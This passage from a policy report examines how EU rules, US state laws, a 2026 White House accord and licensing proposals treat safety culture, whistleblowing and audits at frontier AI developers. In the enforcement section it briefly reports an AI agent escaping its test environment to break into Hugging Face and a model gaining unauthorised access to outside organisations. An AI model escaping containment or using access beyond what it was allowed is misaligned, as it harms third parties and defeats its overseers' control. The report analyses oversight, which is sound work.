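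Such reports could correct a misleading account from the company or show how managers treated a particular warning, but they could not show how common a problem was, since people who report are not a representative sample of staff. A lack of reports would also prove little, for the reason the Boeing portal illustrated.

Anonymity may also be harder to keep once a case is under way. After the Commission issues preliminary findings, the developer receives redacted versions of the documents cited in those findings, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. The Commission's regulation treats anyone who supplied documents voluntarily as having agreed to such access. The outside lawyers must not pass the contents to the developer, and in exceptional circumstances the Commission may withhold a document to protect whoever supplied it. But if only four people received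 an email, the developer may be able to work out who supplied it even from a redacted version.

### What a signature proves

A developer that signs the Code only commits to following it. The European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty if they adhere to the Code, but even full adherence is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code coherently. The taskforce would be well placed to agree on standard survey questions or a minimum response rate. The amended Act requires the Commission to monitor how well participants achieve the aims of codes of practice. It must publish its assessment of whether the codes are adequate, but this requirement does not cover assessments of each signatory's culture.

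Developers that did not sign the Code of Practice, such as Meta, can show in other ways that they meet Article 55. Signatories and non-signatories alike have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

This freedom to choose matters more for culture than for model testing. A developer could hardly claim to have assessed systemic risk without testing its model, but it could argue that good tests and safeguards satisfy the Act without any programme to promote a healthy risk culture. The Office could answer that the Code's drafters derived Commitment 8 from Article 55, but their interpretation does not bind a company that rejected the Code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a stricter expectation that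 providers should have signed the Code or be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so this is an informed reading of the Office's position but not a ruling. Article 91 also applies to non-signatories, but they have not promised to keep the records that Measure 10.1 describes.

### What signatories have to publish

The public may see much less than the Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. It does not require them to say how they meet Measure 8.3. A company can publish its whistleblowing policy, as one of the seven indicators suggests, and keep its survey results and case logs private.

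A published framework may reveal little about a signatory's risk culture. xAI's, for example, offered promises on reporting and a staff survey about a different subject. To compare signatories, an outsider would also need their survey results and some account of what managers changed in response. The Office can ask for both, but it has to protect any business secrets they contain, so the public may not see a comparison even if the Office can make one.

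### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could now evaluate models even before release. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler, or on 29 August according to Mondaq.

One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another set, covering copyright and training data summaries, went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

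Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq uses that term, in discussing the separate rules for AI systems, for requests that a company need not answer. It is unclear from the title alone what a model provider would risk by refusing.

The safety requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both companies had already volunteered documents,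 which the Office judged insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. According to etailment, the Commission declined to comment in September when journalists asked which model versions were involved and whether they were available in the EU. A spokesman did say it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order.

Public descriptions of the requests do not mention risk culture, but questions about it remain possible, because Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, the basis for Commitment 8. The incidents would also justify such questions. Anthropic's models reached outside organisations because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. The Office could establish how the connection arose by asking about security, but to learn about culture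 it would have to ask whether anyone had noticed the connection earlier, whom they told and whether they could have stopped the test.

In early December Mätzler was still drawing lessons for providers from the August requests. The accounts of enforcement from August to December describe requests for information but no fines or formal proceedings against a model provider. If the answers are inadequate, the Office may evaluate the models under Article 92. It is also building secure test environments and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. These resources are better suited to finding out what a model can do than why nobody stopped a test.

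## American audit laws and the 2026 White House accord

None of the main American texts on frontier developers has an equivalent of Measure 8.3, the EU Code's provision on risk culture. California, New York and Illinois rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and California and Illinois also protect some staff who report danger. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. At the federal level, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. These texts address culture only indirectly, mostly through internal controls, which are the procedures, sign-offs and assigned responsibilities a company uses to check that its staff follow its rules.

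### What comes closest to culture in the state laws

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the American term for a safety framework. None of the duties it places on developers mentions culture. The closest are a requirement to describe internal governance in the framework and rules about staff who report danger. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, a news site that tracks Californian legislation, the law bans retaliation and requires large developers to provide an internal process for anonymous reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees can also sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

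New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers less about the developer's organisation. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a renegotiated version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". This is the statement's closest reference to attitudes, and the sections after it cover transparency, incident reporting and company disclosures. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Officials will therefore be able to read a developer's safety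 plan, but the act won't give them either of these ways to learn whether the developer follows it.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It does not mention culture either, but more of its provisions relate to it. A large developer's framework must describe its "internal governance practices", and an auditor must assess the senior staff responsible for implementing the framework. The act also regulates the anonymous reporting channel. The developer must send each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, so the channel must allow replies without identifying the recipient. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

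These rules address the patchy feedback that staff described at Boeing. They also cover people who raise a concern only inside the company, unlike the EU Code's indicator on retaliation. In Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a concern to a manager with authority over her.

The protection has two limits. First, "covered employees" are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so other researchers may not qualify. The state's general Whistleblower Act fills much of this gap, because it applies to all employees, and SB 315 amends it to forbid retaliation for reporting a breach of the new law. Second, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Someone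 who simply thinks that a safety test was too short may not meet either condition. But a developer breaks the act if it fails to comply with its own framework, so staff are better protected when the framework is specific. For example, if it promises four weeks of testing and the team gets one, an employee who reports this is reporting a violation.

### Culture in the NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, explicitly covers culture. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under the fourth category of Govern, teams should commit to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk. The organisation should have policies and practices that encourage critical thinking and put safety first. Its teams should document the risks of what they build and discuss them widely, and it should have practices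 for testing systems, identifying incidents and sharing information.

Even here, much of the evidence an organisation would show is written policy. A company could produce a document encouraging critical thinking without any sign that staff think critically in front of their managers. The third draft of the EU Code had the same weakness where it relied on this category.

The NIST text could still become legally binding in Illinois. A large developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a developer includes NIST's culture category in its framework, it must comply with that category, and the outside auditor must check whether it does. But the act does not specify which standards a developer must choose, so a cautious developer could adopt NIST's guidance on testing and leave out the part on culture.

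### The Illinois audit, step by step

DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls the Illinois act the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act generally follows the California and New York laws but differs from both in requiring such an audit.

The audit applies to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York uses the same figure, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers. In Illinois, a developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar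 year. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little would be exempt, however powerful its models. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The auditor tests compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency report that accompanies each new model, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The anonymous channel and the ban on retaliation are in Section 20. An auditor could therefore complete the required work without finding out whether anyone trusts the channel, or even whether it exists, unless the developer had included the channel in its framework as a governance practice.

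The auditor must provide a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. Designation is easy to check, but to judge empowerment an auditor would have to ask whether the head of safety has a budget, whether she can delay a launch, and what happened the last time she tried. This wording is the closest the state laws come to addressing culture. It also fits the shift that the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes, from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

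The ban on misleading statements may also give auditors a reason to examine risk culture. A developer that tells the public its staff freely challenge launch decisions is arguably making a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the auditor could ask what that statement is based on. The developer would have a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

The auditor has access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and banning copying and note-taking. Such rules are understandable for model weights but would make it hard to compare drafts of a risk assessment and see who softened it.

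The act gives the auditor access to materials but does not mention interviews. Auditors ordinarily question staff, and the act requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so some interviews are likely. However, the act does not guarantee that the auditor can choose whom to interview or speak to them without a company lawyer present.

The developer appoints and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have shown competence and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The act does not require the auditor to have expertise in organisations, the state to approve the auditor, or the developer to change auditors periodically. A developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor for the next.

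The auditor's report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It does not allow them merely to avoid embarrassment, so the public should be able to read a finding that, for example, the head of safety has no real authority. This is more open than the EU Code, which lets a signatory keep such a report private.

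State officials also receive the report with redactions, so they see little more than the public does. The act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, although no provision entitles officials to receive one.

**A bad finding has no automatic consequence.** Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, and only by bringing a lawsuit. A large developer can be penalized if it does not comply with its own framework, fails to publish a required document, skips the audit, fails to report a critical incident or makes a misleading statement. A poor assessment of how far senior staff are empowered is not grounds for a penalty, nor is the lack of an anonymous channel. A developer could publish a damning report on its internal controls and face no penalty, provided it had kept to its framework.

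The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, while the EU's limit is 3%. The publicity is likely to matter more than the penalty, especially if investors and business customers read the reports.

### Who may act as an auditor in California

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither mentions culture or requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. Both define a covered AI audit as one that assesses whichever "internal controls, processes, or systems" behind an AI system or model are necessary for complying with state law. The table compares the laws, whose texts are in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

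| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state does | Designates "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks | Keeps a public registry of AI auditors |
| Whether an auditor has to take part | No | Yes, from 1 January 2029, to sell or conduct a covered audit |
| How the state judges competence | By criteria that it must develop by 1 January 2028 | It publishes what auditors report about their methods and credentials |
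| Independence | No operational or management dependence on the company, and no fee that depends on the result | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no auditing of one's own work |
| Loss of status | Suspension or termination, under procedures that the state must write | Removal from the registry, after notice and a chance to respond |

SB 813 sets the higher standard, because officials must judge whether an applicant is competent. But they look for expertise in the risks that an AI system or model poses. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the bill's purpose in the same terms. A team of excellent model testers could therefore win designation even if none of them knew how to interview frightened staff.

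AB 1405 is more useful for an audit that covers aspects of the organisation. The auditor's report must state whether the company followed the internal safety standards within the audit's scope, and may recommend governance as well as technical measures. It must also list any important gaps in the evidence or access. If a developer refused to let the auditor speak to its safety team and this left such a gap, the report would have to mention it. But the auditor gives the report only to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

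The rule on auditors taking jobs with developers became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. Frontier developers pay well and hire from the same small group of experts. An auditor who hopes to join one next year has a reason to be lenient towards its managers, and it is easier to soften a judgement about culture than a finding that a document is missing. The law is stricter about moves from developer to auditor. Someone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

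SB 53 does not require an audit, so California may end up with qualified auditors who have little work at frontier developers. SB 813 gives developers one reason to commission an audit anyway, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant though not conclusive evidence. A developer that wants an audit mainly for its legal defence will probably prefer a narrow scope.

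The voluntary audits could, in principle, examine a developer's anonymous reporting process, which the compulsory audit in Illinois leaves out. SB 53 requires such a process, so an auditor could argue that it is a control necessary for complying with state law. A developer could reply that the definition covers only controls "implemented for an AI system or model", and that a reporting channel serves the whole company.

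### The White House accord and federal proposals

The accord of September 2026 takes up one page. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports. Meta, which has not signed the EU Code, is therefore a party to the accord. Each company agreed to four layers of "controls and audits":

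1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

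None of the accord's layers mentions culture, reporting channels or retaliation. The board committee comes closest to addressing culture, because the auditor and the internal team send their reports to directors who are supposed to be independent of management. A worried engineer outside those teams has no such route. The accord's wording on empowering an internal team resembles the Illinois phrase about senior personnel. However, Illinois requires an outsider to assess whether the people responsible have any power, while the accord's outside auditor checks only the controls.

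The accord lets the companies decide most of what the Illinois act specifies. It has no terms on who may serve as auditor, who pays, what records the auditor may see or how much of the report the public gets. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no set testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually cover some of these matters.

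If the auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the accord contains no penalty if the problem goes unfixed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing".

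A company that breaks a public promise it signed risks its reputation, and possibly a lawsuit for misleading investors or customers, but only if people outside the company find out. Under the accord, the evidence goes only to the company's own board.

OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal law limited to the four steps would require outside audits but no review of how staff discuss risk or what happens to those who object. The discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", from a bipartisan pair of members of Congress, would go further than the accord on who does the auditing. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar scheme is feasible.

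A federal law could also change audits in Illinois. The state must designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of its own, if those rules are strict enough. One condition is that they require independent audits of a developer's catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois audit. The condition does not mention internal controls or the empowerment of senior staff, the parts of the Illinois audit closest to risk culture, so developers that follow the federal rules could avoid being audited on them.

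### A launch sign-off that a silent company could pass

Auditing a company's controls does not amount to auditing its culture. Some people might argue that it does, because controls are the habits a company has written down, and an auditor who checks whether people follow them is observing how the organisation behaves.

A developer's framework requires five reviewers to read the risk assessment before each launch and sign a form that has a space for objections. The company launches 12 models and updates in a year. The auditor finds all 12 forms, each signed by all five reviewers and dated before the launch, with no objections. The control has worked every time, and the developer has complied with its framework.

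Two very different companies could produce those forms. In one, the reviewers raised their concerns weeks earlier and the engineers dealt with them, so there was nothing left to object to. In the other, a reviewer recorded an objection the year before and then lost her place on the next project, and her colleagues learned not to object. To tell these companies apart, the auditor would need earlier drafts of the assessments, private interviews with the reviewers and information about what happened to the reviewer who objected. The framework does not require the company to keep or provide any of this.

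A good auditor might be suspicious of 60 signatures without a single objection. If she found that the reviewers usually had 40 minutes to read a 200-page assessment, she might write that the review was a formality. She would then be assessing culture, whatever her contract calls it. But if the framework requires only a signature, she would still have to conclude that the developer had complied.

Controls reveal a bad culture when it leaves traces, such as missing forms, signatures dated after the launch, and problems that managers promised to fix but never did. These are all signs that people put the schedule first. Repeated failures of this kind are good evidence of a weak culture, but a clean record does much less to show that a culture is strong.

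### The case for stopping at controls

A strength of auditing controls is that two competent auditors who look at the same forms should reach the same answer, while two people who interview the same 30 employees about their willingness to object might not. The company can also check an audit finding, produce the missing document or fix the procedure.

Culture is harder to judge than paperwork, which matters most when a penalty depends on the assessment. The Illinois attorney general has to win a civil lawsuit to penalize a company. It would be much easier to show a judge that the company's framework requires five signatures and a form has three than to prove that the company had an unhealthy attitude to risk. American courts can also refuse to enforce a law so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids, and a duty to have a good culture would be an obvious target for that challenge. Such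 a vague duty would be open to abuse too, because an official who disliked a company for its politics could find fault with its culture more easily than with its paperwork.

Auditors may also lack the methods to assess culture. When the California legislature considered an earlier version of AB 1405, a witness for the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. Citizen Portal reports her testimony and that of Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose audits give people confidence in a company's finances. The chamber objected to AI audits in general, but its objection applies more strongly to audits of culture. Ellerveld's comparison also fits audits of controls best, since financial auditors mainly check records against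 agreed rules.

Controls can also improve a culture without anyone measuring it. Staff who receive the monthly updates that Illinois requires, and see that the company acted, have a reason to use the channel again. If the law requires the right procedures, trust may follow, and an assessor's opinion of the company's attitudes would add little.

These are good reasons not to fine a company for its culture, but weaker reasons to keep culture out of an auditor's report. In Illinois, the auditor already has to assess how far senior staff are empowered, and no penalty depends on the answer. Legislators could add confidential interviews or a staff survey on the same terms, and a company that disagreed with the findings could publish a reply.

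The argument about courts is also weaker than it seems. Judges and juries in retaliation cases regularly decide whether a manager's stated reason for demoting someone was the real one. The Californian employees who can sue under SB 53 would ask a court to decide that kind of question. Such a case concerns what happened to one person, which is easier to prove than the attitudes of a whole company. It also begins only after someone has spoken up and suffered for it, so there may never be a case at a company whose reviewers have learned to sign and say nothing.

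## Safety culture as a condition of permission to develop AI

In Illinois, the attorney general has to prove that a developer broke the law. Under a licensing rule, the developer would instead have to make its case to a regulator, and could not train or release a model until the regulator accepted it. The EU Code and the laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require such permission before training. Several researchers have proposed requiring it, and some of them would make the developer's safety culture part of the case. They use "safety culture", the nuclear industry's term, instead of "risk culture".

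### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator choose categories of risk and set the highest acceptable probability for each. A developer would have to show that its work keeps each risk below the threshold. The paper's illustrative figures include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. It does not specify whether these probabilities apply to a year, a model or everything a company does, whereas the American nuclear goal it cites is defined over time, as core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

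The safety case is "affirmative" because a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the *Challenger* accident that earlier safe flights did not guarantee the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the O-ring erosion. On this view, a developer could not rely on a run of uneventful releases to show that its next model is safe.

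Most of the evidence would be technical, covering the model's outputs, internal workings and training. The proposal adds operational evidence about information security, emergency response and safety culture. A safety case "could require" a developer either to provide evidence of its safety culture or to receive "sufficiently high scores" for it from independent assessors.

An independent assessor can look for evidence that a developer chose to leave out of its own submission. But the wording would let a regulator accept the developer's evidence alone, and it gives culture only as an example of what a regulator might ask for. Wasil and colleagues would ideally have a regulator review technical and non-technical evidence together, but they do not discuss whether excellent results on model tests could make up for a poor culture.

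Culture belongs in such a case because the technical evidence usually assumes that staff follow the procedures. Take an invented developer and a threshold of 1 in 100,000. The risk from a project is 1 in a million if staff apply every safeguard, and 1 in 1,000 if they skip one under pressure. If they skip a safeguard in a share *q* of projects, the average risk is:

(1 − *q*) × 0.000001 + *q* × 0.001

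This stays below the threshold only if *q* is less than about 0.9%. At 3%, the risk is roughly three times the threshold. A regulator that ignored culture would in effect assume that *q* is zero. But surveys and interviews are far too crude to distinguish a developer at 0.5% from one at 3%, so a regulator could not simply put a culture score into the calculation.

### What nuclear review missions do

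The assessment method comes from the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues describe its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART), groups of international experts who visit nuclear plants. The teams read documents, conduct interviews and surveys, examine the organisation's record of decisions, and watch how staff carry out procedures. According to the paper, they use this evidence to judge aspects of culture such as leaders' commitment, training, communication, risk reporting, and the money and staff available for safety.

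For these details the paper cites a 2016 IAEA report, *Performing Safety Culture Self-Assessments*, which concerns organisations that assess themselves. Outside assessors can use the same methods but may get different results. In a self-assessment, the organisation chooses the interviewees, keeps the raw answers, and can treat a bad result as a list of things to fix. If its licence depended on the result, it would have a reason to avoid finding problems.

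The IAEA sends an OSART mission to a nuclear plant at the government's request. The team compares the plant's practices with IAEA safety standards and leaves recommendations and suggestions, which can be checked in a follow-up visit. National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether the plant may operate. The missions show that outsiders can examine an organisation on site in some depth. They offer little support for a minimum score, because the teams do not pass or fail plants.

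Whether an assessment team was invited also affects what managers tell it. Managers who have asked for advice have some reason to describe their problems. A frontier developer would have much less reason to do so if the assessment were compulsory and a training run depended on the outcome.

### Culture audits in a proposed treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require culture audits. The treaty would cover models above a threshold of computing power, in civilian and military projects, and would need the United States and China as members to be effective. National AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the models at intervals during development. Accredited private bodies could audit the developer's security and governance.

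The governance audit would assess whether a developer has "sufficient risk management procedures and a safety culture". Culture would then be an explicit subject of a compulsory audit, which it is not under the Illinois act. But the wording gives an auditor little basis for judging culture, because every company has some attitude to safety. The treaty would have to define how good that attitude must be.

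It is also unclear what would follow from a bad audit. Under the proposal, member states should ensure that development of a model stops if the safety institutes determine that it poses an unacceptable risk, but there is no similar provision for a developer that fails the culture audit. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that regulators could consider evidence about models, security and governance together when deciding whether to permit development. A poor culture might therefore count against a developer without being enough to stop development.

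They make a more modest argument for starting security and governance audits before any treaty exists, which is that the audits would, at a minimum, increase transparency and put pressure on developers to prioritise safety. Someone would have to publish the results for this to work, but the audits would not need a pass mark.

The choice of private auditors follows earlier research on other high-risk industries, which found that governance audits are more established there than model audits and less likely to expose sensitive information. This seems right for organisation charts and risk procedures but less convincing for culture. An auditor may have to read about a dangerous capability to learn why the safety team that found it lost an argument about a launch.

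### Why Manheim would not start with an audit

David Manheim's preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) treats safety culture as a foundation for other safety measures. In a short summary, *Safety culture for AI is important but isn't going to be easy*, he argues that most safety measures become box-ticking if people do not care about safety, as when fraudulent companies undergo audits or car makers cheat on emissions tests. Audits, standards and risk analysis can help people who do care to do better.

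Manheim therefore thinks audits are most useful once a company already prioritizes safety. For the near term he sees one other use, which is that an audit could make a lack of safety common knowledge, so that customers, officials and other companies know about the problem and know that everyone else knows. Neither use involves withholding permission to develop AI.

His argument is a problem for a licensing rule, because the developers that most need an assessment are the ones most likely to treat it as a formality, which would make their results the least reliable. An assessment could still be useful. Car makers' emissions cheating shows that companies will cheat on tests, but the cheating took some effort, and regulators could act once outsiders discovered it.

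Manheim also doubts that AI companies can simply copy the nuclear industry's methods. People pay more attention to a risk when they face it regularly or suffer personally when something fails, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on other people. Developers have also inherited habits of openness from academia and of speed from start-ups. Safety cultures in other industries rely on routines for present dangers, such as checklists and exercises, which he thinks do not suit most AI risks. He suggests substituting red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and regular analysis of future risks. An assessor could check whether a developer does these things and, with more effort, whether it changes its plans because of them.

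### Licensing plans that leave culture out

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, would require some developers to demonstrate safety but would not require an assessment of their culture. The rules would depend on the computing power used in training. Below a "danger threshold", nothing would change. Above it, a developer would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", only a new international institution could develop models.

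All the evidence Miotti suggests is about the AI system. A developer might show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting around the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Government inspectors would verify the results. Safety culture is not a condition of permission, and the closest provision is a recommendation to protect whistleblowers and audit AI facilities, listed among the ways for a government to detect an emergency.

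Miotti recommends a moratorium threshold of 10^24 operations. The Illinois act's threshold for a frontier developer is 100 times higher, so any company it covers would have trained, or started to train, a model that Miotti's plan reserves for the international institution. The company could not get a licence for such a model, however good its safety culture.

Other plans also seem not to make safety culture a condition of development. Scholefield and colleagues report in their review that many proposals for international agreements make continued development depend on the results of model evaluations, and that many also require information security. They cite particular treaty proposals for both points, but for safety culture they cite a study of auditing and Manheim's preprint. They cite *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, for its views on computing thresholds and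 not for any condition on culture.

The case for leaving culture out is stronger if a developer can prove that a system is safe, because it then matters much less whether its managers listen to bad news. Miotti concedes, however, that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety in practice. Until they do, a regulator has to rely partly on the developer's choice of tests, its reading of the results and its willingness to report the bad ones, all of which culture affects.

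### What a licensing rule would have to settle

Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal under which firms would need a licence to train models above a threshold. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to serve anyone without a licence, so being denied one could have serious consequences. The proposals leave open several questions that a regulator would need to answer if it made culture a condition of such a licence.

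Wasil and colleagues refer to scores but do not propose a way to calculate them. They give eight examples of aspects that nuclear assessors examine. Suppose an assessor scored each aspect from 1 to 5, and a developer needed an average of 3.5 for a licence. A developer with a 4 on seven aspects and a 1 on risk reporting would average 3.6 and get its licence, although its staff report almost nothing. A developer with a 3 on all eight would be refused. A minimum score for each aspect would stop the first developer, but the regulator would then have to decide which weaknesses are too serious for other strengths to offset.

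To justify a pass mark of 3.5 instead of 3 or 4, a regulator would want evidence that companies scoring below it have more accidents. The nuclear industry has hundreds of reactors and decades of operating records, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and a catastrophe at one of them is what the licence is meant to prevent. Even the questionnaire study of bank units set no score at which a bank becomes safe. The first pass mark for AI developers would therefore be a judgement. The probability thresholds in *Affirmative safety* would be judgements too, but they at least refer to a harm that people can debate.

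Assessing safety culture requires qualified assessors. The IAEA's teams have experience of nuclear safety. An equivalent team for AI would need someone who understands model testing and someone who knows how to study organisations, and few people can do both. Scholefield and colleagues mention proposals to accredit private auditors based on their governance and compliance with standards. Accreditation would help exclude careless firms and firms that lack independence, but it would not show that an auditor can recognise a frightened team. California's new scheme for designating verifiers has the same limitation.

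*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) recommends a body to set standards for AI audits, like those in other fields. It also calls for auditors to examine the whole development process, not only the finished product, so that auditing does not become "safety washing", a show of safety without the substance. Such a board could specify how assessors choose interviewees, how many they need and how two teams should reconcile different scores. It could also send two teams separately to the same developer and compare their scores. If one team gave the developer 3.2 and the other 3.8, whether it met a pass mark of 3.5 would depend on which team's score was used.

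A developer that loses permission to train a model could lose a great deal of money, and on appeal it would reasonably ask to see the evidence. Much of that evidence would be confidential interviews. If the regulator discloses them, managers may identify the people who complained, but the developer cannot answer the accusation without them. A reviewer independent of the first team could read the full file, or a new team could repeat the assessment. Repeating it is fairer to the developer, but by then everyone in the company would know which answers led to the refusal.

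**A rule for renewal.** A safety case for a model can end when the developer withdraws the model, but a company's culture has no such end point. A licence that depends on culture could last for a fixed period, with an early review after events that can change the culture, such as a chief executive leaving, a safety team resigning or a competitor releasing something better. But Manheim points out that cultures are hard to change once established. A developer that fails a review is unlikely to have a different culture three months later, though it may have a new training programme and a better survey. The regulator would have to decide whether to restore the licence on the basis of promises or wait until staff have seen managers act differently. Any oversight between renewals would need its own rules.

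A regulator would also need to decide when the condition applies. If a licence covers only the release of a model, the assessor examines the company after it has trained the model and perhaps used it internally for months. If the licence covers training, the assessor must judge the company's future behaviour from its past projects. A new company would have no past projects, so it might need a provisional licence for smaller models first.

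### Objections to a pass-or-fail judgement

Nuclear assessors can compare what staff do with accepted safe practice. They know roughly how operators should respond to a faulty valve. But Manheim says that people do not generally agree about the risks of AI, and that a safety culture usually requires such agreement. Hatz finds the same concern in the literature on domestic regulation, where researchers list ambiguous safety goals among the problems AI presents. An assessor who fears a loss of control might therefore give a low score to a company that listens carefully to its staff but considers that danger remote, in which case the score would measure the company's agreement with the assessor.

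A regulator could partly solve this by stating which risks count, as Wasil and colleagues propose. Some signs of a bad culture also do not depend on anyone's view of AI. Managers who disagree about the risk of extinction can agree that a company should not punish an engineer for an honest warning, change an evaluator's findings without telling her, or ignore its own written limits. A regulator can use these signs to identify gross failures, but they do not justify a distinction between scores of 3.4 and 3.6.

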